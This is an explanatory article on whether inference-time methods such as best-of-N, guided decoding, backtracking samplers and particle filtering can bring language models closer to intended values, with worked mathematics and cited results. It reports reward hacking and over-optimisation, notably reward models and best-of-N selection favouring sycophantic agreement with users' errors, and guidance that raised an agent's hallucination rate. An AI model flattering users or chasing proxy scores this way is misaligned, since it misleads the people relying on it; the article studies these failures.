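# Whether inference-time value adjustment can close the gap between a language model's behaviour and its intended values

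## The gap and the ways of adjusting a model at inference time

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then usually train it again to behave like a helpful assistant. The resulting assistant often departs from what its developers want. For example, it may agree with a user's mistaken belief or give advice that the company's policy rules out. The developers can train it again, or they can keep its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) fixed and change how they generate text from it. Researchers call the second approach inference-time alignment, where inference means running a trained model.

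Whether such adjustment can fully produce the intended behaviour depends on two easily confused factors: how well the method optimises its score, and whether that score measures the right thing.

### How a model writes and how developers train it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the response so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws a token at random from them, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different responses. A model's behaviour on a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over whole responses, and every method below changes that distribution without changing the model's weights. The base model is the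 model that supplies those weights. It may already have had alignment training, so a finished chat assistant can be a base model.

To push a model towards better responses, developers need a way to score them. They show human raters, or another AI model, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They then train a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, to predict those choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

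σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten to every score for a prompt would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work in training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe three stages. The model first learns to imitate good example responses. Next, developers fit the reward model to the recorded preferences. In the last stage the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights so as to maximise

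average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Take the responses that the changed model gives, ask how many times likelier each has become than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed, the answer is zero. If the starting model split evenly between two responses and the changed model always gives the first, that response has become twice as likely and the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. The penalty preserves the quality of the language and discourages the model from chasing high scores into text where the reward model is unreliable. (The exact solution of this trade-off, the tilted distribution, is the starting point of the theory in the next section.)

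Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It changes the weights directly to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

Both methods work well enough that most chat assistants have been trained with one or the other. The case for adjusting at inference time is mostly practical. Retraining is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues note that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that retraining can overwrite knowledge stored in the model, and that outsiders cannot retrain a proprietary model.

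### Two value functions and two gaps

"Value function" has two meanings in this subject. One is the score a complete response would get if someone could apply the developers' intended values to it without error. "True reward" is a clearer name for this score. Developers usually can't compute it, so they use a proxy reward, a computable stand-in such as a reward model.

The other meaning of "value" comes from reinforcement learning, where it is the expected final score of an unfinished response. From here on, "value function" refers to this meaning. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines it for safety as the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the words so far, if the base model continues as usual. A response to a dangerous request that opens with a cheerful promise to explain everything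 has a low value, even though nothing in it is harmful yet. A value function forecasts whatever score it is defined on, so if that score is a bad proxy reward, even a perfect forecast will have the proxy's flaws.

The distance between a model's actual and intended behaviour has two parts. The optimisation gap is how far the adjusted model falls short of the best achievable behaviour under the proxy reward. The specification gap is the shortfall that arises because the proxy reward differs from the true one. The residual gap is the distance from the intended behaviour that remains after adjustment, and either part can cause it.

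Suppose a reward model scores flattery as helpfulness, and a user asks for comments on her plan, writing that her savings will double in ten years at 5% interest. One possible response points out that they would grow by about 63%, and another congratulates her on her foresight. The reward model gives the correction 1.2 and the congratulation 2.0, which corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that raters would choose the congratulation. A method that samples two responses and returns the higher-scoring one may draw two corrections. The user then gets the right answer, but an optimisation gap remains because the method missed the response with the highest proxy reward. With fifty samples, the method will very probably draw the congratulation and return it, which closes the optimisation gap but gives the user a worse answer. Researchers use the terms over-optimisation and reward hacking for raising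 the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls.

That example is invented, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) document the pattern in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled increasing numbers of responses from an ordinary instruction-trained model and kept the highest-scoring one each time. As the number of samples grew, the model endorsed the user's error more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The selection procedure was identical in both groups, so whether harder optimisation helped or hurt depended on the reward.

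How the reward comes to favour flattery is less settled. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred with rejected responses in three large preference datasets and found only weak support for the obvious explanation, that human raters like agreement. The preferred response was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. What a reward model learns about flattery can therefore vary considerably with who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

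The model that imitates the raters can introduce a second distortion. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to opinionated questions so that they flattered the user, changing as little else as they could. Human judges chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did much the same. Proprietary chat models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The test used only 100 questions per type of bias, but a difference that large matters because developers increasingly use such models in place of human raters. The specification gap can therefore arise because raters prefer something other than what the makers intend, or because the scorer misjudges what raters prefer.

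### Measuring how much of the gap closes

Papers on inference-time methods often summarise their results as a percentage of the gap closed:

gap closed = (adjusted score − unadjusted score) / (target score − unadjusted score).

If the unadjusted model scores 40, the adjusted one 70 and the target is 90, the adjustment has closed 30 points of a 50-point gap, or 60%. A negative percentage means the adjustment widened the gap.

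The share of the gap closed depends on the target. In the same example, a target of 100 would lower the figure to 50%, and a target of 65 would raise it to 120%. Figures above 100% occur in practice. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) adjusted the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and their target was the chat version that Meta had trained from it. On the open-ended part of TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions, the untuned model gave a true and informative answer 53.9% of the time, the adjusted model 85.1% and the chat model 79.6%. By the formula, the adjustment closed 121% of the gap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use the same formula for training methods but take a perfect benchmark score as the target. With that target, the TruthfulQA figure would be 68%.

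Neither figure measures distance from the intended values. The Llama 2 chat model was trained with RLHF and has whatever specification gap its reward models had, so closing 100% of the gap to it means matching its score on that test. A perfect benchmark score is also a proxy for the intended values. On TruthfulQA, two trained classifiers decided which answers counted as true and informative.

A small denominator also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in score. Research on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, uses a similar formula called "performance gap recovered". *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a recovery of 127% in one experiment. The weak model scored 11.4%, the target 19.6% and the best variant 21.8%, so each percentage point of accuracy added about 12 points of recovery.

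A method that closes much of the gap on one model may not do so on another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models. On a production-scale model, the method improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise.

### The families of method

Inference-time methods fall into five broad families, which differ in what they change, how much access to the base model they need, and how much computation they add each time somebody uses the model.

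| Family | What it does | Access needed | Extra cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Samples N complete responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward | Text only | N responses to write and score |
| Guided decoding | Reweights or searches over next words, or short blocks of text, using a reward model or value function | Output probabilities; text can suffice for blocks if the model will continue a partial response | Scoring at every word or block |
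| Transfer of logit differences | Adds the difference between a small trained model and its untrained version to the base model's word scores | Output scores or probabilities | Two small models running alongside |
| Activation steering | Adds a vector to the model's internal activations | Activations | Very little for a fixed vector |
| Instructions in the prompt | Tells the model how to behave, or shows it examples | Text only | A longer prompt on every request |

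Only best-of-N and guided decoding normally use an explicit proxy reward. The other families use a small model's training, a set of contrasting examples, or a written instruction to stand in for the intended values. The two questions still apply to these methods. For example, a model can fail to follow a written instruction, or can follow one that doesn't capture what its author meant.

Best-of-N is the simplest method to run, since it requires only a reward model and the ability to query the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) calls it widely used. The computation it needs grows in proportion to N, although the samples can run in parallel. Its weakness is that it can only choose among responses that the base model writes, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats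 as fundamental to sampling-based methods in general. Researchers use the term coverage for how much probability the base model already gives to the responses that the intended values favour. If that probability is 1%, sixteen samples contain at least one such response about 15% of the time, and a hundred samples about 63%. If it is one in ten thousand, a hundred samples contain one about 1% of the time.

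Guided decoding intervenes earlier, while the model is still generating the response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a word-by-word version, which calls the scorer once for each word, and a block version, which samples several short blocks, keeps the best and continues from there. For the same number of candidates, the block version processes about as much text per second as best-of-N, and it can commit to the opening of a response without waiting for complete drafts. Tree search requires more computation because it maintains several partial responses at once; *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes the computational overhead as significant. Intervening less often can reduce computation. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) intervenes only where the model is most uncertain about the next word, and it achieved its best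 balance of alignment and efficiency when steering 20–80% of the words.

Logit-difference transfer applies the effect of training a small model to a larger one. In Liu and colleagues' version, proxy-tuning, the large model runs at every word alongside a small trained model and the same small model before training. The difference between the two small models' scores is then added to the large model's scores. Running the three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly trained model at 13 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. Running them in parallel on separate chips removed most of the delay but required more hardware.

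Access to the model is the harder constraint. When the researchers tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely words and could not continue a partial response, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. The original method also requires the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions byte by byte, and steers a Llama 3.1 model with a pair of small OLMo 2 models from a different developer.

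Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) explains that the usual method is to record activations on examples with and without some property, such as truthfulness, and use the difference as a steering vector. Adding a ready-made vector takes very little computation compared with running the model, though versions that optimise the intervention during generation take more. Because steering requires access to the model's internals, hardly anyone can use it except the developer and others who hold the weights. It is also less predictable than this method suggests. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which steering had inconsistent effects, or the opposite of the intended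 one.

Prompting needs the least access to the model. Pan and colleagues cite a method called URIAL, in which one general instruction and three worked examples made models without any alignment training perform comparably to trained ones. The model must process this extra text on every request, which takes computation and uses up room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Prompts can also change behaviour unintentionally. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, as a personalised assistant might, the rate of inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points.

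## Theory: steering word by word with an exact or a flawed value function

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution. A method that doesn't change the model's weights can aim for the same solution, and with a perfect value function it would reach that solution by choosing one word at a time. The value functions that developers can build contain errors, so much of the theory is about how those errors accumulate over a long response and whether better sampling can undo them.

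### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of writing the response y, and let r(y) be the reward of that response. Multiply each probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results add up to one:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Researchers call q the tilted distribution, because it tilts the base model towards high rewards. To see that it solves the RLHF objective, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Now put this expression in place of the reward in the training objective. For any distribution π over responses, the terms in p cancel and leave

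average reward under π − β · KL(π, p) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, q),

where KL(π, p) is the KL divergence of π from p. The first term on the right is the same for every π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is q itself. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, obtains the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and treats the penalty as a budget that ties a system's behaviour to its vendor's baseline.

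The identity also implies that every other distribution falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from q. *GIST* (2026) and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) both use it this way. Maximising the penalised objective therefore becomes a problem of sampling from q, since a method that draws its responses from q has no optimisation gap on that objective.

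A value function makes it possible to draw from q in the order in which a language model writes. Let V(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might complete that prefix. This is a value function in the usual sense, with exp(r/β) as the score that it forecasts. Adding up q over every completion of a prefix gives p(prefix) · V(prefix) / Z. Dividing the result for a prefix plus one more word by the result for the prefix alone gives the rule for the next word:

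q(word | prefix) = p(word | prefix) · V(prefix + word) / V(prefix).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the rule with the same ratio. In practice, the software multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate word by the value of the text that word would produce, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws the next word from them. A word becomes more likely than it was under the base model exactly when it raises the value.

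For example, a model might begin with the word A or B, each half the time. A good ending has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0. A good ending follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, a good ending has weight e², about 7.39, and a bad one has weight 1. The value of A is therefore 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75, and the value of B is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64. Because the two words started out equally likely, steering raises the probability of A from 50% to 6.75 / (6.75 + 1.64), or 80%. The same rule then adjusts the choice of ending.

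| | First word is A | Good ending after A | Good ending after B | Good ending overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Adjusted, β = 0.5 | 80% | 98.5% | 45% | 88% |
| Adjusted, β = 0.25 | 89% | 99.8% | 86% | 98% |

The adjustment is exact in both cases, yet 12% of the endings are still bad at β = 0.5 and 2% at β = 0.25. If the target is 100% good endings, the adjustment closes 76% and 96% of the gap, respectively. The rest of the gap remains because the objective also penalises departures from the base model. For any reward of 0 or 1, exact adjustment multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the result also depends on the base model's success rate. A model that writes good endings only 1% of the time would reach 7% at β = 0.5 and 36% at β = 0.25.

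A developer can shrink this remainder by lowering β. As β approaches zero, q approaches the base model restricted to its highest-scoring responses. But a lower β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier savings example, where the reward model scored the congratulation 0.8 higher than the correction, exact adjustment multiplies the odds in favour of the congratulation by about 5 at β = 0.5 and by about 25 at β = 0.25.

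### Why the exact value function is out of reach

The value of a prefix is an average over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add twenty more tokens. A developer can sample some continuations and average their scores, but if good continuations are very rare, the sample will probably contain none.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no general shortcut exists unless a whole class of problems believed to be hard is actually easy. They show that even computing the probability that a response ends at exactly a given length is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy an arbitrary logical formula.

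The proof builds a language model around such a formula. If the formula has m variables, the model first writes m random bits, which assign a random value to each variable. It stops there if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one extra symbol before stopping. Each next-word probability is easy to compute because checking one assignment is easy. But the probability that the model stops after m bits equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute it exactly could count the satisfying assignments.

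Some requirements remain easy to meet. If the text must open a certain way, the model can start from that opening. If the model has a bounded memory, as a simple Markov chain does, dynamic programming can also handle many requirements on the whole text. For a general language model, no such method exists for whole-text requirements such as exactly twelve syllables. Pachet and Roy see this as an explanation for why chatbots so often miss a metre by one syllable.

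The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, for models built to be difficult. It doesn't show that ordinary requests are this hard, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that approximate values are sometimes tractable where exact ones are not. In practice, developers usually approximate the values by training a network to predict the scores of sampled continuations, so it matters how much damage the approximation does.

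### How small errors grow

Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when the next-word rule uses an estimate that is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. In their first example, the base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability. A response earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. The target is the base model restricted to responses with reward 1, so each letter under the target is a or b with equal probability.

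The true value of a prefix without a c is 2/3 raised to the number of letters still to come. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε for prefixes that end in a, and correct for all others. The sampler then chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%.

The error at each letter is tiny, but it is always in the same direction. After 100 letters, the response contains on average 2.4 too many a's, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation of the count is 5. After 10,000 letters, it contains on average 238 too many, and the standard deviation is only 50. The excess grows in proportion to the number of letters, H, while the standard deviation grows with √H, so the discrepancy measured in standard deviations grows like ε√H.

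Rohatgi and colleagues prove this growth for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000, using a normal approximation.

Every response in this example still earns the full reward, but the sampler loses the base model's mix of responses, which the KL penalty is meant to preserve. In a version of the example with an explicit penalty, the shortfall on the penalised objective grows in proportion to response length.

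In the second example, the error lowers the reward itself. The base model generates random bits, and the reward is the fraction of ones. Under the target with β = 1/H, each bit is a one 73% of the time. Suppose the value function lags by one step, giving each prefix the value that was correct before its latest bit. Its estimates are always within a factor of two of the true values. But it gives 0 and 1 the same value as candidates for the next bit, so the guidance has no effect and the output has 50% ones, as in the base model.

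Errors do not build up in this way if the value estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimate for every prefix equals the average of the estimates for its one-word extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The estimates are then the exact value function for a slightly different reward, and the sampler draws exactly from that reward's tilted distribution. The optimisation error becomes a small specification error whose size doesn't depend on the length of the response. Values derived from the ratio between a trained model's word probabilities and the base model's are automatically consistent, but a network trained to predict scores directly isn't guaranteed to be.

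Instead of sampling, beam search extends a fixed number of partial responses at each step and keeps those with the highest values. This can fail even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the response earns a reward of about 0.002 whatever follows. If the first bit is 0, the response earns 1 when the last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, which averages about 0.001. Beam search therefore drops every response that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 partial responses, and it ends up with a reward of about 0.002. A sampler that draws responses in proportion to base probability times reward earns at least 1/3 on average.

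### Repairing the errors by backtracking

The late value function is useless for choosing the next bit, but one step later it shows whether the previous bit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues use this information in VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), a sampler that can undo earlier choices. VGB generalises a random walk that the computer scientists Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for approximate counting.

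VGB treats the possible responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a word, and the leaves are the complete responses. At each step, the sampler either adds a word or deletes the last one, with probabilities in proportion to these weights:

- adding a word: p(word | prefix) × estimated value of the longer prefix
- deleting the last word: estimated value of the current prefix

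(For technical reasons, it also stays where it is half of the time.)

In the example of the late value function, the sampler deletes a newly added 0 on its next move 65% of the time, but a newly added 1 only 41% of the time. It adds zeros and ones equally often but is more likely to remove a 0, so the ones accumulate. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, it adds too many a's, but it also deletes a newly added a 51.2% of the time and a newly added b only 48.8% of the time.

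These corrections cancel the errors exactly. Once the walk has run long enough for its distribution to stop changing, it moves from a prefix to a longer one as often as it moves back, whatever the value estimates are. The rate in each direction is proportional to the longer prefix's base probability times its estimated value. A complete response connects only to the prefix one word shorter, so the time the walk spends at the response is proportional to the response's base probability times its own score. If that score is exact, the complete responses follow the tilted distribution, no matter how wrong the earlier values are.

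Errors in the values affect how long the walk takes. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final score is exact, the number of steps needed to come close to the target grows like H²(1 + ε)⁴. The walk may then be partway through a response, so one may have to run it again, up to about H times. This brings the total to about H³ steps, which a modification can reduce to H². That is far more work than writing the response once, but far less than drawing whole responses until one succeeds, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average in the three-letter example with 100 letters.

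A developer can compute the required exact final score for a proxy reward, by running the reward model on the finished response, but not for the true reward. VGB can therefore close the optimisation gap but not the specification gap.

A trained network may not satisfy the uniform bound on errors, because it may be badly wrong on a few prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result that needs neither the uniform bound nor an exact final score. It requires the relative error to be small on average, in both directions, over prefixes that the target distribution would produce. The guarantee is weaker. Leaving aside a fraction δ of the target's responses, VGB produces each response with at least δ / (48H(1 + ε)²) of its target probability. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, VGB could produce a response about 58,000 times less often than the target distribution would. If the goal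 is a high reward and the finished responses can be scored, applying best-of-N to VGB's responses can make up for this.

Even this assumption is stronger than what training normally guarantees. Developers train a value function on the base model's own responses, so they learn how accurate it is on those responses. If the base model rarely produces good responses, the value function can be almost perfect on average and useless on the good ones. Small absolute errors don't guarantee useful guidance either. If only one of the 2⁶⁰ possible 60-bit strings is acceptable, an estimate of zero for every prefix of up to 30 bits is wrong by at most about one in a billion, but it gives no guidance on how to choose those bits. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that under either of these weaker conditions no efficient algorithm can succeed in general. Smarter sampling can't overcome this limit, because the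 value function lacks the necessary information.

Their experiments are small, and all use rewards of 0 or 1 that a program can check. On the three-letter task with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to the target than the plain word-by-word sampler, and its advantage grew with length. In another test, they trained a small language model on balanced strings of brackets, mostly square ones, and gave it an opening made only of round brackets. With about the same number of calls to the model, two block-by-block methods did not beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity at any of the settings they tried.

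The results with a pretrained model were more mixed. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model by current standards, was used to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70, but it was no better than the plain sampler at matching the mix of data types, and hardly better in the number of distinct cases. When the same model wrote sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent over a broad range of settings. The practical version stops at the first complete response, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. Most of the gains still required extra computation. None of the tests used a reward model of human preferences, so they are evidence only about the optimisation gap.

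Later work has extended VGB. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that it belongs to a wider family of random walks that can rewind, and *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to language models that fill in words in any order. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) adapts it to models that produce images or robot movements by gradually removing noise, where backtracking means adding some noise back. The paper proves that, as with VGB, errors in the intermediate values slow the method down but don't change its target, as long as the final reward is exact. But a mismatch between the steps that remove noise and the steps that restore it biases the result.

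All of these methods need to return to an unfinished response and continue from there, which some commercial interfaces don't allow. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) shows how many more samples a learner can need under that restriction. For example, a model might slightly favour the correct next word along one hidden path and choose at random once it has left the path. Suppose the path is 100 words long, with two options at each step and a 60% chance of the correct one. A learner who must start every response from the beginning needs at least 3 × 10²¹ attempts to tell apart two such models that differ only at the last step. Seeing the full word probabilities along each attempt doesn't help. If the learner can return to a saved prefix, about 38,000 samples are enough to reconstruct the whole path with 95% confidence. Rege studies training, but proves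 that the same exponential difference arises for the KL-penalised objective used here.

### Following many partial responses at once

VGB has to take its steps one after another, whereas particle filtering can extend N partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At each step, the algorithm adds a word to every particle and weights each particle by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws N particles in proportion to their weights, which tends to duplicate promising particles and drop poor ones.

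Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

√(H² · C · (D + 1) / N).

C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single next word, and D measures how far the estimated values distort the distribution over prefixes. D only has to be small on average, so occasional large errors weaken this result less than they weaken the main guarantee for VGB. The time needed also grows only in proportion to H if the particles run in parallel. But the formula can require a great many particles. For 100 words, C = 2 and perfect values, it requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

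Fewer particles may be enough, but the number must still depend on length. Even with perfect values, standard particle filtering needs at least on the order of √H particles, although the simple next-word rule would need only one. Resampling makes each particle's survival depend on the others, which adds noise. Golowich and colleagues remove that problem with a variant that accepts or rejects each extension independently. They also prove that when the values are wrong by a constant factor, every method of this kind that never looks ahead needs a number of particles that grows nearly as fast as log H.

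Their experiments support the theory when the goal is faithful sampling. They asked a small model for a story while steering it with value functions of varying accuracy, and the less accurate ones produced larger sampling errors. On mathematics, the method with 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of Math500 problems. But when they varied the value function on ten of those problems, the versions that caused larger distortions in the distribution often led to more correct answers.

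They suspect that a more extreme value function is better at eliminating wrong partial solutions, even if it also eliminates some correct ones, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer. Distance from the tilted distribution is therefore an incomplete measure of success. It suits a developer who wants to preserve the base model's range of behaviour but can mislead one who wants only the highest reward.

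### Agents that act in stages

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. Steering them raises the same problem on a larger scale, with sequences of actions in place of words. Agents can also backtrack less often, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses harnesses, the software around an agent that divides its task into subgoals and guides it within each one. The paper calls a partly completed task recoverable if some continuation can still lead to the right answer. The probability of final success is the product of the probabilities of staying recoverable at each stage, so ten stages at 95% each give about 60%.

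Their model of guidance has the same form as the tilted distribution: it multiplies the probability of each course of action by a weight. At any stage,

log-odds of staying recoverable with guidance = log-odds without guidance + Γ,

where Γ is the logarithm of the average weight on recoverable courses of action divided by the average weight on unrecoverable ones. Guidance helps when Γ is positive and harms when it is negative. Whether the favoured actions look sensible at the time makes no difference if they rule out success later.

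Modest effects of guidance compound over many stages. Suppose an unguided agent has an 80% chance of staying recoverable at each of ten stages, and so succeeds 11% of the time. Guidance that gives recoverable actions twice the average weight of the others raises the chance per stage to 89% and overall success to 31%. Guidance that gives recoverable actions half the average weight of the others lowers these figures to 67% and 2%.

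Wang and colleagues conclude that strengthening guidance makes good guidance better and bad guidance worse. This conclusion is less general than the formula, because it requires that strength change the size of Γ but never its sign. With the exponential weights used earlier, the sign can change. Suppose that recoverable actions always score 1, while unrecoverable ones score 3 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise. With weights of exp(λ × score), an agent that chooses recoverable actions 80% of the time without guidance does so 83% of the time at λ = 0.5, 79% at λ = 1 and 42% at λ = 2. This is a small example of over-optimisation, in which recoverable actions score higher on average but a few unrecoverable ones with very high scores dominate when guidance is strong.

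The experimental evidence is limited. In a chart-analysis task, Wang and colleagues gave an agent increasing amounts of guidance and measured how often it hallucinated, meaning it gave answers the data didn't support. Guidance that rewarded compliance over evidence raised the hallucination rate from 20% to nearly 90%. Guidance that tracked the evidence left the rate near 35%, regardless of the amount. The prediction that more bad guidance increases hallucination held up well, but the theory also implies that more good guidance should reduce it, which didn't happen.

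Dividing the task into subgoals has a similar trade-off. An agent may be unable to reach subgoals that are too large, but each additional subgoal is another point where the work can go wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate rose as the number of subgoals increased from one to six, then fell as it increased to ten. Under the researchers' theory, another prescribed stage is worth adding only if it reduces the risk in the remaining work by more than the risk it introduces, so more capable agents need fewer prescribed stages. In one task, an agent with only the first three steps prescribed finished, while the same agent with a full ten-step plan kept revising its intermediate decisions and never finished.

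## Theory: choosing among whole responses with an imperfect reward model

A method that scores only finished responses doesn't need a value function, so forecasting errors can't accumulate from word to word. But it still depends on a reward model that is wrong about some responses. Theoretical work on best-of-N and related methods studies how much these errors reduce the true reward, and whether a better rule for choosing among the samples can limit the loss.

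### Regret, reward error and coverage

The standard framework comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). For a fixed prompt, a method can sample responses from the base model, along with their probabilities, and score them with the reward model. Rewards range from 0 to a maximum, taken here as 1. A response y has true reward r*(y), proxy reward r(y) and probability p(y) under the base model.

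The first quantity in the framework is regret, the true reward lost:

regret = average true reward of the comparator − average true reward of the method.

The comparator, π*, is a better way of answering the prompt, such as a hypothetical model that always gives an excellent response. Regret includes any true reward a method loses by missing good responses or by relying on wrong scores.

The reward model's mean squared error is

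ε² = average of (r(y) − r*(y))² over the base model's responses.

A reward model that is off by 0.1 on every response has ε² = 0.01, and so does one that is exactly right 99% of the time and off by 1 the rest of the time. ε² doesn't distinguish between them, although the second is far more dangerous if its mistakes are overestimates.

The coverage coefficient compares the comparator with the base model:

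C = average of π*(y) / p(y) over the comparator's responses.

Suppose the comparator is the base model restricted to good responses, and the base model writes a good response one time in sixteen. Each good response is then sixteen times as likely under the comparator as under the base model, so C = 16. A higher coefficient means that the base model covers the comparator's responses less well.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε² and a comparator with a coefficient no higher than C for which

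regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the right-hand side is ¼ × √0.16 = 0.1, so no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a tenth of the scale, however much computation it uses.

For example, suppose the base model's responses fall into sixteen equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. The true reward is 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the others. The mean squared error is then 0.4² / 16 = 0.01, and a comparator that always answers from the better group has C = 16. Any method must choose at least one of the groups no more than a sixteenth of the time. If that is the better group, the method's average true reward is at most 0.525, and its regret is at least 0.375. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because they would all have the same score.

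This is a worst-case result, so a real model with these numbers need not lose 0.1. If its reward model errs only on responses that deserve low scores, and still scores them low, regret can be zero. The theorem limits what a developer who knows only C and ε² can guarantee.

### How far best-of-N moves the model

Ignoring ties, best-of-N returns a response only if the other N − 1 samples score lower. Let F be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-N then multiplies the probability of that response by N · F^(N−1), which is never more than N. With N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* on this ratio because it requires only samples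 and scores, whereas many commercial interfaces don't reveal the probabilities of responses.

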